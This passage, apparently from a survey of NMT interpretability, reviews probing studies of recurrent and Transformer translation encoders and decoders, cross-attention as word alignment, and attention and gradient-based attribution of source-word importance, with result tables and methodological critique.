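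A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison. In English, looking up each word's most frequent tag gives the right part of speech about 92% of the time. A probe on a trained network also needs to beat the same probe on an untrained one, because random weights can preserve a lot of information about the input. Zhang and Bowman (2018) even found that untrained LSTMs were better than trained ones for identifying the original word. Another control is a network that learned a different task from the same sentences, such as copying them. If the probe does worse on that network's vectors, learning to translate made a difference.

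### Morphology, syntax and meaning in recurrent encoders

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, probed two-layer LSTM encoders with attention, trained on translated TED talks. These are the part-of-speech accuracies for models that translate into English and take whole words as input:

| Source language | Word vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
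|---|---|---|---|
| German | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| French | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Czech | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |

Accuracy rose in the first layer, presumably because context helps with ambiguous words, and fell slightly in the second. Belinkov and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent, but in a Czech encoder that built its words from characters, accuracy rose in the second layer, from 79.1% to 80.6%. The second layer still improved translation by 1.11 BLEU points in an Arabic-Hebrew model. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that higher layers have more to do with word meaning, but they had not yet tested this.

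In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) used semantic tags to test what each layer's representations contain. These tags separate uses of a word that share a part of speech. For example, *herself* is reflexive in *Sarah bought herself a book* but adds emphasis in *Sarah herself bought a book*. A translator needs to distinguish the two because Spanish uses *se* for the reflexive and *misma* for emphasis.

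The researchers trained four-layer LSTMs to translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and one more to copy its English input. The translation figures below are averages over the five languages.

| Layer | Part of speech: translation | Part of speech: copying | Semantic tag: translation | Semantic tag: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 87.9 | 87.4 | 81.8 | 81.2 |
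| 1 | 92.0 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 84.5 |
| 2 | 91.7 | 88.3 | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| 3 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 87.6 | 82.9 |
| 4 | 91.9 | 86.9 | 88.2 | 82.1 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the first layer. Semantic accuracy rose by only about 0.4 points between layers 1 and 4, although the gain was statistically significant for every language except Chinese. Part-of-speech accuracy peaked in layer 1 for three languages and in layer 4 for French and Spanish. There is therefore only a slight progression from syntax in lower layers to semantics in higher ones.

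The part-of-speech scores are also no better than lookup, which reaches 91.95%, but the semantic scores are clearly better than lookup's 82.00%. The copying model reproduced its input almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 96.6, but its fourth layer scored five or six points lower than the translation models' fourth layers. Learning to translate evidently makes these distinctions easier to read from the vectors.

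Higher layers brought the largest gains for discourse relations. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* with the word *and*, which needs one semantic tag when it joins clauses and another when it joins shorter expressions. The layer-1 probe often confused the two tags. The researchers also looked at three cases where only layer 1 agreed with the annotation. The annotation was wrong in two of them, so the scores may slightly understate how good layer 4 is.

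The probes beat lookup more clearly on morphology. The tag for German *empfängt* ("receives") includes person, number, tense and mood, so there are hundreds of possible tags. With character-based encoders, the probes reached 80.5% for German and 85.2% for Czech, compared with 68.3% and 70.4% for lookup. In four-layer models with subword tokens, layer 1 was again the best single layer, but a probe that received all four layers did better, so some of the information was spread over the higher layers.

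Representations from higher layers were better for predicting grammatical relations, and the difference between layers was much larger than for semantic tags. The probe received the vectors of two words that annotators had linked and predicted their relation, such as subject or object. This was easier than parsing, which also requires finding the links. At every distance between the two words, each layer did better than the one below. As the distance grew, accuracy dropped by up to 25% in low layers but by less than 5% in high layers.

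Depth alone doesn't explain this. In untrained networks, accuracy rose at the first layer but fell sharply after that. The copying model reached about 80% in layer 4, compared with 88% for the translation models. The early studies of Transformer attention lacked this comparison by layer and distance, though the results here are for recurrent encoders and measure what their vectors contain rather than where a model attends.

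The benefit of higher layers doesn't depend only on distance. Words such as *however* and *hence* connect to a main verb 7.73 words away on average, compared with 3.34 for semantic relations overall, yet they gained almost nothing from higher layers. There are few such words, so even a low layer can memorise their role.

Cross-attention may affect what the encoder learns too. In the 2017 experiments, removing it lowered part-of-speech accuracy for an Arabic encoder from 89.62% to 74.10%. This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues' claim that attention makes no difference to the syntax a model learns, but the poorer vectors may just reflect a poorly trained model, because translation quality also fell sharply, from a BLEU score of 24.69 to 11.88.

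### Four tasks on Transformer encoders

Raganato and Tiedemann probed the same seven Transformers whose attention weights they had turned into trees. They tested part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging, chunking (dividing a sentence into short phrases) and name recognition. Their probe was a small decoder layer with one attention head that had to write out the whole sequence of labels. The table gives precision for the English-Czech model. Layer 0 here is the first full encoder layer. The last column gives the error rate for sentence length, which is based on whether the probe wrote the right number of labels in the part-of-speech task.

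| Layer | Part of speech | Chunks | Names | Semantic tags | Length errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.13 | 90.28 | 91.18 | 83.99 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 92.79 | 92.98 | 93.29 | 84.84 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 93.20 | 93.56 | 93.83 | 85.17 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 92.24 | 93.46 | 93.23 | 85.34 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 91.66 | 92.68 | 93.72 | 85.29 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 87.14 | 90.87 | 92.62 | 86.27 | 19.1 |

Raganato and Tiedemann conclude that lower layers contain more syntactic information and higher layers more semantic information. Part-of-speech precision peaked in layer 1 or 2 in five of the seven models, but in layer 4 for Russian and layer 0 for Turkish. Semantic tagging peaked in layer 3, 4 or 5 in all seven, though the best and worst layers were less than a point apart in the Estonian and Turkish models. Name recognition, which they count as a semantic task, mostly peaked in the middle layers.

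Raganato and Tiedemann also conclude that information about sentence length starts to vanish after the third layer. In the part-of-speech task, the top-layer error rate was 19.1% for the Czech model and 33.3% for the Finnish one. The error rate didn't rise in the semantic task, and for Czech it fell from 13.56% to 11.68%. They attribute this to the short test sentences, which averaged 6.4 words.

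The two conclusions may not be independent. If the probe leaves out a label, the labels after it may no longer line up with their words, so part of the drop in part-of-speech precision could come from the length errors. Semantic tagging had neither the rising length errors nor the drop in precision.

The design also let the probe attend to the whole sentence, so success at a layer doesn't show that a word's own vector contained its tag. It included no lookup baseline or untrained encoder for comparison. The results agree with those from recurrent models, but they are weaker evidence than the neat ordering suggests.

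### What happens to the original token

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, asked how the training objective affects what a layer keeps. They trained Transformers of the same size, with the same starting weights and source sentences, on three tasks: translation, where they studied the encoder; language modelling, where the model predicts the next word from the preceding ones; and masked language modelling, where it has to recover words that the researchers have hidden or replaced.

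To measure how much information about the input token $T$ remained at each layer, they grouped the vectors into 10,000 clusters and estimated the mutual information between the token and its cluster $C$:

$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

With only two, equally common tokens, this would be 1 bit if no cluster contained both, and 0 if every cluster contained equal numbers of each.

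In the language model, information about the current token fell sharply from layer to layer. This makes sense because the top layer has to predict the next token, and much of the detail about the current one doesn't help with that. In the masked model, this information fell at first but recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to produce the word at the same position.

The translation encoder lost some information about the token, but much less than the language model did. The encoder doesn't predict any words itself, and the decoder probably needs the exact source word. Even so, the vectors for *is*, *are*, *was* and *were* became mixed in the translation encoder, whereas the masked model separated them again.

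The difference in objectives may also explain an earlier result by Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), who probed recurrent networks for phrase structure. In their language model, accuracy rose up to a certain layer and then fell, while in their translation encoder it kept rising to the top. Voita and colleagues suggest that a language model has to discard information about the past as it forms its prediction, while a translation encoder doesn't have to.

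The token at the same position contributes an estimated 41% of an encoder's output vector in a bilingual model and 47% in a multilingual one, according to a later attribution analysis. More than half therefore comes from other positions. This is consistent with the small loss of identity that Voita and colleagues found, since a word can still be recognisable when it accounts for less than half of its vector.

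The translation encoder preserved position information better than the other two models did. Even in its top layer, the vectors for different occurrences of *it* were noticeably ordered by their place in the sentence. This makes it less likely that information about sentence length disappears. If the last token's vector indicates its position, it also indicates the sentence's length, and Raganato and Tiedemann's probe may have had trouble extracting that length. In LSTMs, by contrast, single units that track position make length easy to read.

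Voita and colleagues also blocked attention to one token in one layer and measured how much the other tokens' vectors changed. In the first layer of the translation model, rare tokens had an extreme influence, which fits the rare-word heads found in the pruning experiments. But when they trained a model with 10% of its input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared. They suspect the rare-word heads result from overfitting, which makes it less plausible that those heads exist because rare words indicate the topic.

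### Where the translation appears

A source word's vector may also contain information about its translation before the decoder runs. Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, measured this in six-layer models. They trained a linear map from each layer's vectors to the model's frozen output classifier and counted how often the classifier picked the correct target word.

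For the decoder this is simple, because each position already has a next word to predict. Encoder vectors are in source order, so Xu and colleagues rearranged them with the decoder's cross-attention weights. They combined the attention matrices $A_i$ of all 48 cross-attention heads:

$$T_E = A^{T}E, \qquad A = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_i A_i$$

$E$ contains the encoder vectors, and the learned weights $p_i$ sum to 1, so each row of $T_E$ is a mixture of source vectors for one target word. The results below are for English-German. The last two columns give the points lost by bypassing one attention sublayer in the decoder layer being tested.

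| Layer | Encoder accuracy | Decoder accuracy | Loss without self-attention | Loss without cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 40.73 | 13.72 | – | – |
| 1 | 41.85 | 20.52 | 3.06 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 43.75 | 26.06 | 5.03 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 45.49 | 34.13 | 7.45 | 6.34 |
| 4 | 47.14 | 55.00 | 15.57 | 19.68 |
| 5 | 48.35 | 66.14 | 3.54 | 10.30 |
| 6 | 49.22 | 70.80 | 0.67 | 1.77 |

Encoder accuracy started high and rose steadily. Because English and German share some subwords, Xu and colleagues repeated the test on Czech-English and found a similar pattern, with encoder accuracy rising from 41.87% to 49.39%. They conclude that translation begins in the source word vectors and continues through the encoder.

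In a control with a random encoder, but with alignments still taken from the trained model, the probe got 23.66% of the words right at both the word vectors and the top layer. A probe can reach that score by learning translations for arbitrary vectors. Trained word vectors raise it by about 17 points, to 40.73%, and the six encoder layers add another 8.5.

The encoder and decoder columns aren't directly comparable. The encoder probe uses cross-attention weights from a decoder that had the reference prefix, which helps it find the right source word. The decoder's word vectors represent only the previous target word, not the source sentence, so their low score is expected. It doesn't mean that the early decoder layers do little useful work.

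Xu and colleagues tried translating without cross-attention, by passing each encoder vector through its linear map and straight to the output classifier. This gives one target token per source token, in source order. At the top encoder layer, the output scored 13.45 BLEU, compared with 33.26 for the full model. When only single words were counted, ignoring order, it scored 48.6, compared with 62.0 for the full model. The word vectors alone scored 33.1 on that measure. Much of a translation's vocabulary is therefore available from the encoder, but the decoder has to supply much of the word order and the fit between words.

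In the decoder, the fourth layer made the largest difference, raising accuracy by nearly 21 points. Bypassing either kind of attention there lowered accuracy considerably. Self-attention and cross-attention mattered about equally in layers 1 to 3, while cross-attention mattered more in layers 4 to 6. This fits the pruning results, where the surviving cross-attention heads were mainly in higher decoder layers. But these losses were measured by probing right after the altered layer. A later layer might have made up for them, so they don't show how much the final translation would suffer.

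Belinkov and colleagues got a rather different result when they probed recurrent decoders. In an English-Arabic model, the decoder state predicted the part of speech of the word it had just received with 86.71% accuracy, but that of the next word with only 43.9%. They inferred that most of the computation for predicting the next word happens in the output layer. This is hard to accept as stated, because the usual output layer just multiplies the state by a matrix and can't add source information that the state lacks. The probe may have failed to extract information that the output layer could use.

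Based on their results, Xu and colleagues moved layers from the decoder to the encoder and trained new models. This made decoding up to 2.3 times as fast, with small gains in quality. A model with 18 encoder layers and four decoder layers gained 1.42 BLEU points on English-German and was 1.4 times as fast. That model has 22 layers instead of 12, so the gain may come partly from its size. The experiment shows that a shorter decoder can be enough if the model trains with it from the start, but it doesn't show that the lower layers of the original decoder were idle.

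*DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) tests encoder layers without training a probe. The decoder attends to the vectors from an intermediate encoder layer instead of the final one, then generates an output as usual. Tests on models for translation, speech recognition, question answering and logical reasoning showed that low and intermediate encoder layers already solved simpler subtasks with high precision.

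If the model's own decoder produces a good output from an early layer's vectors, that is strong evidence that they contain the right information. A bad output is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because the decoder was trained on top-layer vectors and may fail on a lower layer that contains the same information in an unfamiliar form.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

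Belinkov and colleagues call their probing results correlational, because the translation model may not use the information a probe can read. *On the Sub-Layer Functionalities of Transformer Decoder* (2020) makes the same point about work on encoders and examines how the decoder's attention sublayers use the source and the target prefix.

The connection between probe scores and translation quality is uncertain too. Raganato and Tiedemann found that models with higher BLEU scores generally had higher probe scores. But their models also differed widely in training data size, and more data could improve both scores independently. In recurrent encoders, Bisazza and Tump (2018) found no correlation between how accurately a model encoded source morphology and how well it translated.

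Another objection is that the probe may learn the task by itself. Zhang and Bowman found a reasonable gap between trained and random networks only when they reduced the probe's training data. Xu and colleagues reply that their probe is weak compared with the frozen output classifier it feeds. But the probe contains a 512 by 512 matrix trained on the full translation data, so this argument alone isn't very convincing. Their result with a random encoder is more convincing, because accuracy was much lower and didn't improve between the word vectors and the top layer. The information therefore probably came from the trained encoder, but this doesn't show that the decoder uses it.

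Testing whether a neuron controls a property of the translation requires changing that neuron. Bau and colleagues altered the LSTM neurons that best predicted gender, but usually failed to change the gender of the translated noun, so a neuron that predicts a property well may give little control over it.

Raganato and Tiedemann also tested whether a new decoder could use the encoder's representations. They froze the encoder from their English-German model and trained an English-Turkish model around it. On the 2017 news test set, the original English-Turkish model scored 6.93 BLEU. The model with the frozen encoder scored 7.82, and 8.72 when they let the encoder continue learning. With the encoder frozen, the new decoder had no other access to the source sentence, so it must have used information in the encoder's vectors. The experiment doesn't identify that information, which may have little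 to do with parts of speech or semantic tags.

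## How the decoder finds the source word it is translating

The decoder gets information about the source sentence only through cross-attention, so the obvious way to find the source word it is translating is to look at the cross-attention weights. A recurrent model with one attention layer has one set of weights for each target word, and these often agree fairly well with word alignments made by people. A base Transformer has 48 sets for each target word, one from each cross-attention head, so researchers must first choose which to use.

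### From attention weights to word alignments

The usual method takes one decoder layer, averages the weights of its eight heads, and links each target token to the source token with the highest average:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{n=1}^{8} \alpha^{(n)}_{ij}, \qquad a_i = \arg\max_j W_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha^{(n)}_{ij}$ is the weight that head $n$ gives source token $j$ when the decoder predicts target token $i$. Suppose there are two heads. When the decoder predicts *drew*, one head gives *hat* 0.5 and *gezeichnet* 0.4, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The averages are 0.3 for *hat* and 0.6 for *gezeichnet*, so the method links *drew* to *gezeichnet*.

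The method links tokens, so Garg and colleagues counted two words as aligned if any of their tokens were linked. It gives every target token exactly one link, even if the word has no counterpart in the source or has several. To reduce such errors, researchers usually align the sentences in both translation directions and merge the results, starting with the links found in both.

The alignment error rate (AER) varies greatly between decoder layers. For German-English, Garg and colleagues measured an AER of at least 90% in each of the first three layers, 41.2% in the fourth, 32.6% in the fifth and 56.3% in the sixth. The fifth of the six layers also had the lowest AER for Romanian-English (33.4%) and English-French (17.0%). The statistical aligner GIZA++ did much better than the fifth layer for German-English, with an AER of 18.9%.

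### Aligning the input token or the output token

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, traced much of this gap to an error of one step. Because the decoder's input is one token behind its output, the step that takes in *drew* in *She drew the solar system* predicts *the*. If the highest weight at that step is on *gezeichnet*, this is the wrong source word for *the* but the right one for *drew*. Chen and colleagues therefore aligned each target token using the weights from the following step, when that token is the decoder's input:

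$$a_i = \arg\max_j W_{i+1,\,j}$$

The table combines the German-English results of the two studies. The models differ, so only the pattern is comparable.

| Decoder layer | AER for the output token (Garg and colleagues) | AER for the input token (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 91.0 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 94.5 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 41.2 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 32.6 | 80.5 |
| 6 | 56.3 | 81.5 |

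The lower layers were attending to the translation of the word the decoder had just written, although the first column alone might suggest they were attending at random.

This division makes sense because the residual connections carry the input token's vector upwards, so a position in a low layer still mostly represents the input. The prediction forms only as the layers add information. To check this, Chen and colleagues used a probe to identify the input and output tokens from the decoder's vectors. It identified over 98% of the input tokens at every layer, but at most 83.5% of the output tokens at any layer, and the output tokens were especially hard to identify at the low layers.

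Another reason is that the decoder sets its attention weights before it picks the next token. If both *has* and *drew* could follow *She*, the decoder uses the same weights whichever it picks, even though the two words correspond to different source words. At the next step, the decoder has the chosen word as input and can attend to the matching source word.

With alignments from both directions merged, the change of one step brought attention close to GIZA++:

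| Language pair | Output token | Input token | GIZA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-English | 28.1 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| French-English | 16.0 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Romanian-English | 30.9 | 23.9 | 26.0 |
| Chinese-English | 28.9 | 20.2 | 18.5 |

Chen and colleagues chose the layers without human alignments, by finding the pair of layers whose links agreed best between the two translation directions. This method always selected layer 3. Averaging the weights over all layers raised the German-English AER from 17.9% to 45.5%, presumably because attention in the higher layers mostly concerns the next word.

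These results show that the attention weights contain good alignments, but the best ones can't explain why the model chose the word being aligned. The weights that align *drew* most accurately come from the step after the model wrote it, so they can only have influenced later words.

Not every study fits the division into low and high layers. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, also tested a six-layer German-English Transformer, and got their lowest AER, 54.0%, in layer 4, with 82.4% in layer 5. All six layers did worse than simply linking words that often occur together in the training data, which gave 53.0%. For Chinese-English, layer 3 was best. They suggest that higher layers attend to larger units of meaning than single words. But the top two layers would also be expected to align poorly if the study measured alignment for input tokens.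 It may have done so, because its equations start the decoder state for a target word from that word's own vector, although Chen and colleagues list the study among those that align the output token.

The pattern also changes during training. In the German-English model of Chen and colleagues, layer 4 first aligned the input token and later the output token, while layer 6 got worse at aligning the output. They suspect that layer 6 can gather other information once layer 5 finds the right word. In a larger English-German model, Garg and colleagues found the lowest AER, 42.7%, after only five epochs. The finished model had an AER of 66.5% when they averaged the attention weights. Better translation evidently doesn't require average attention to look more like a word alignment.

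### Heads for the current and next word

An average over a layer can hide differences between its heads. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Transformer Attention for Multilingual Translation*, measured the heads separately. They trained one base Transformer on all six translation directions between English and German, French or Romanian, then fine-tuned a copy of it for each direction. They also trained a separate base Transformer from scratch for each direction.

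The test for a head was how often its highest weight fell on the source word that human annotators had aligned with the target word. It was run for both the current target word (the decoder's input) and the next one. It covered only content words, such as nouns and verbs, because function words often have no clear counterpart.

Four heads in the first three decoder layers aligned the current word well, with accuracies from 68% to 88% across the six translation directions. Eleven heads in layers 3 to 6 aligned the next word, with accuracies from 56% to 83%. The most accurate of these were mostly in layer 5, which is consistent with Garg and colleagues' layer averages.

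Zhang and colleagues suggest that the decoder uses the two types of head in sequence. Decoder self-attention can attend only to the words already written, but the encoder's vector for the source counterpart of the current word also contains information about the source words that follow. The lower heads can retrieve this context, and the higher ones can use it to find the next word to translate. The order of the layers fits this account, but Zhang and colleagues didn't switch off the lower heads to see whether the higher ones became worse at finding the next word.

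The same heads generally aligned the next word in all six directions, even though the languages order their words differently. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning for a single direction lowered the accuracy of the best next-word head by one or two percentage points in four directions and left it unchanged in two, while the average BLEU score rose from 28.11 to 28.82.

They explain this by cooperation between heads. A source sentence can have several good translations with different word orders, so different heads may propose different words to translate next. After *She*, for example, one head could attend to *hat*, which leads to *She has drawn*, and another to *gezeichnet*, which leads to *She drew*. If so, no single head needs to match the reference translation every time. As evidence, they counted how often at least one head in layer 5 attended to the right word:

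| Direction | Best next-word head, before | After | At least one head in layer 5, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 83 | 82 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| French to English | 83 | 83 | 96.9 | 96.8 |
| Romanian to English | 82 | 81 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| English to German | 83 | 81 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| English to French | 79 | 77 | 95.3 | 95.4 |
| English to Romanian | 78 | 78 | 94.3 | 95.2 |

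This is weak evidence that the heads cooperate. Most of the changes are tiny, and at least one of several heads would probably be right even if they didn't cooperate. In the fine-tuned German-English model, layer 5 has five next-word heads with accuracies of 66% to 82%. If their errors were independent, at least one head would be right about 99.9% of the time. The actual figure is lower, so the heads often miss the reference word together. A better test would be to switch off one head and check whether the model produces a different word order.

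Models with higher alignment accuracy didn't always translate better either. In five of the six directions, the best current-word head was less accurate in the fine-tuned multilingual model than in the model trained on that direction alone, but the fine-tuned model had the higher BLEU score in all six.

Decoder-only models have alignment heads too, but their attention weights must be handled differently because the source sentence is only part of the prompt. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a simultaneous translation system in which a Gemma model translates while the speaker is still talking. To find the alignment heads, the researchers scored every head on sentence pairs that another language model had aligned, then kept the eight highest-scoring heads for each language pair. These heads were concentrated in a small part of the later layers.

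On 78 test examples, an average of 81% of the attention went to parts of the prompt outside the source text. Only 17% went to source tokens, about half of which the system was not yet allowed to use. The system therefore compares only the weights within the source text. This can show which source token gets the most weight from a head, but not how much the source matters compared with the rest of the prompt.

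### Training a head to align

Garg and colleagues also trained a Transformer to align and translate at the same time. They picked one cross-attention head in the fifth decoder layer and added a penalty for differences between its weights and a given alignment:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} - \frac{\lambda}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j} G_{ij}\log \alpha_{ij}$$

$I$ is the number of target tokens. If the given alignment links target token $i$ to two source tokens, $G_{ij}$ is 0.5 for each of them and 0 for the others, so the head should divide its weight between the two. The best results came with $\lambda = 0.05$.

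Training on alignment labels from an ordinary Transformer's fifth layer lowered the German-English alignment error rate (AER) from 32.6% to 25.4%. Giving the decoder the whole target sentence when it computed the alignment lowered the AER to 20.2%. Using labels from GIZA++ instead lowered it to 16.0%, better than GIZA++ itself. In a larger German-English model, BLEU stayed between 33.1 and 33.2 across these changes.

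Garg and colleagues showed that one attention head can learn to produce accurate alignments without harming translation. Because a penalty trained this head to match alignment labels, the result doesn't show that ordinary heads do the same. It also doesn't show that the model uses the head to translate. The researchers trained only one head this way so that the model could rely on the others instead, and the unchanged BLEU score is consistent with it doing so. Switching off the trained head would test whether the model uses it.

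In the best version, the decoder runs twice, once with later target words masked to produce the translation and once without the mask to produce the alignments. The head can therefore align a word using the target words that come after it, which weren't available when the model chose that word.

Chen and colleagues froze the whole model and trained a separate alignment module on top of it, so translation was unaffected. Trained on labels from the model's own attention, the module reached an AER of 15.4% for German-English. Like a successful probe, this result is evidence that the model's vectors contain accurate information about alignment.

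### Do alignment errors cause translation errors?

Li and colleagues didn't rely on attention for their main alignments. They replaced one source word's vector with zeros and measured how much the probability of a target word fell:

$$R(y_i, x_j) = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{\setminus j})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the target prefix and $x_{\setminus j}$ is the source sentence with word $j$ zeroed out. If the probability of *drew* falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when *gezeichnet* is zeroed out, the score is 0.5. They linked each target word to the source word with the highest score. On reference translations, the AER was 41.8% for Chinese-English and 42.8% for German-English.

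They applied the same procedure to the target prefix and divided the target words into two groups, according to whether the most influential word was in the source (source-driven) or in the prefix (prefix-driven). About 70% were source-driven. For Chinese-English, the alignment error rate was 33.0% for source-driven words and 63.3% for prefix-driven words, and the German-English results were similar. The statistical aligner fast-align was also worse on the prefix-driven words, so part of the difference comes from words that are hard to align by any method.

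Li and colleagues then checked whether wrong alignments coincided with translation errors. They gave the model the reference prefix and counted an error whenever its most probable next word differed from the reference. The table gives the error rates in percent.

| Language pair | Target words | Right alignment | Wrong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English | Source-driven | 35.3 | 53.9 |
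| | Prefix-driven | 32.9 | 44.0 |
| German-English | Source-driven | 24.2 | 38.3 |
| | Prefix-driven | 26.4 | 32.4 |

In every group, errors were more common when the alignment was wrong, and the difference was larger for source-driven words. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when the model generated its own translations and they counted the reference words missing from them. They conclude that alignment errors are likely to lead to translation errors.

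The causation could easily run the other way. If the model gives the reference word a probability of only 0.02, removing a source word can't lower it by more than 0.02. The source words' scores will then be close together, and the wrong word may get the highest score almost by chance. When the probability is low, the model also probably prefers another word. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that the AER generally fell as the probability of the target word rose.

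Using reference translations makes this problem worse because they contain words the model would not have produced. Li and colleagues instead had people align the model's own translations of 200 Chinese sentences. On these, their method had an AER of 20.4%, compared with 25.2% for fast-align. The figures aren't directly comparable with those for the reference translations, but they suggest that the model's alignments are much better for words it produced itself.

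### Changing the attention weights

If the source word with the highest attention weight explains a prediction, moving the attention elsewhere should change the prediction. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on a recurrent German-English model with one attention layer. They let the model translate normally, then altered the attention weights at each step separately and checked whether the model still predicted the same word. They kept the rest of the translation fixed so that an error couldn't spread to later words.

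In one example from Moradi and colleagues, the model translated the German word *verfügbar* as *accessible* while attending mostly to that word. When they removed all the attention from *verfügbar* and put most of it on *alle* ("everyone"), the model still predicted *accessible*.

They tried three alterations on the whole test set: shuffling the attention weights so that a different word got the highest weight, giving all source words equal weight, and removing the word with the highest weight. The first four rows below give the share of predicted words that stayed the same. The remaining rows cover other changes they made to find out which parts of the attention mattered.

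| Change to the weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 33% | 6% |
| Equal for all words | 53% | 11% |
| Highest removed | 52% | 15% |
| Any of these three | 68% | 21% |
| All set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Only the highest kept | 71% | 83% |
| Highest kept, others made equal | 86% | 86% |

Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention can't reliably explain the model's decisions. This is convincing for many function words. The model still predicted the end-of-sentence token, which they counted as a function word, under at least one of the three alterations to attention 94% of the time. They suggest that the model predicts this token using units that track length.

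But the results are more favourable to attention for content words. For 79% of them, all three alterations changed the word the model chose, while keeping only the most attended source position preserved 83%. The model therefore usually depended on that position to choose a content word. Only three alterations were tested, so others might have preserved more words.

The *verfügbar* example also doesn't prove that the original attention was irrelevant. The encoder's vector for *alle* contains information about neighbouring words, and *verfügbar* comes right after it. The model may have had enough information at either position to produce the same word. Moradi and colleagues accept an explanation as valid only if it has no contradictory alternative, but this rules out any case in which two sources of information can each produce the same word.

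The function words also need some information from the source, since only 9% of them remained when all the attention weights were set to zero, and those were all commas. A Transformer might respond differently, because changing the weights in one layer leaves the cross-attention in the other layers intact.

### Gradients and source-word importance

In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) aligned words with gradients, which show how sensitive a prediction is to each source word's vector. Unlike attention weights, the gradient for *has* can differ from the gradient for *drew* at the same step. The score for a source word with vector $e_j$ is

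$$\psi(x_j, y_i) = \frac{\partial P(y_i)}{\partial e_j} \cdot e_j$$

The sign of a source word's score matters for alignment. In one example, a method that ignored the sign gave the German word *nur* ("only") a high score for the English word *should*, although the reference translation left *nur* out. The signed score was strongly negative, which means that *nur* made *should* less likely and was not the word being translated.

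A gradient describes only very small changes, so it can miss a word's importance when the model is already almost certain. If the probability is 0.99, a small change to *gezeichnet* may have almost no effect, although removing the word would. To reduce this problem, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the word vectors 30 times and averaged the scores. These are the AERs for German-English with both directions merged:

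| Model | Attention | Single gradient | Average of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 37.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| LSTM | 36.9 | 38.6 | 23.7 |
| Transformer | 42.3 | 77.4 | 29.0 |

Averaging was essential for the Transformer. But the comparison with attention is unfair to the Transformer because its attention weights came from the last layer, which is not the best one for alignment. Good alignments don't require gradients, since Chen and colleagues got 28.1% from an earlier layer's attention to the output token and 17.9% for the input token.

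He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, judged gradients by their ability to predict the effect of changing the source. They used integrated gradients, which start with all the source vectors at zero and move them to their real values in small steps:

$$\text{IG}(x_j, y_i) = e_j \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(y_i \mid \alpha e)}{\partial e_j}\, d\alpha$$

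Here $e$ is all the source vectors together. In practice, they added up the gradients over 300 steps. The sum includes a word's contribution from the steps where the probability is still rising, even if the gradient is nearly zero by the last step. They then summed each source word's scores over the whole translation to rank the words by importance.

Researchers tested the integrated-gradients ranking of word importance by deleting the top-ranked words, replacing their vectors with zeros, or swapping them for other words of the same part of speech. In Chinese-English translation with a Transformer, altering the five words ranked highest lowered BLEU by over four points more than altering five random words, and by about one point more than altering the words with the most attention. The gradient ranking also did better than attention in the other language pairs and in a recurrent model.

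This is more direct evidence of influence than agreement with human alignments is, because the researchers changed the input and measured the output. But their attention ranking again used the Transformer's last layer, so using a better layer might have narrowed the gap. The test also shows which source words matter for the translation as a whole, not which one produced a given target word.

He and colleagues also used the scores to find source words that the model had under-translated, or failed to translate properly. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of flagged words that were under-translated with the share of under-translated words that were flagged. With 15% of the words flagged, integrated gradients reached 0.342 and attention only 0.119, both too low for a reliable error detector.

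Later work supports using attention as a partial guide. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) compares attention with attribution scores in models that transcribe or translate speech. Single heads matched the scores poorly, but averaging the heads in a layer improved the match. Michel and colleagues had already ranked heads by gradients. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that gradient scores correlated with the effects of modifying heads directly and required less than 4% of the computation.

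Attribution scores don't work well as a replacement for cross-attention. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes experiments that fed attribution scores from one translation model into another model's attention. This worked well in encoder self-attention but rarely helped in cross-attention, and replacing the cross-attention weights entirely often caused large drops in BLEU.

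### Human alignments and the model's reasons

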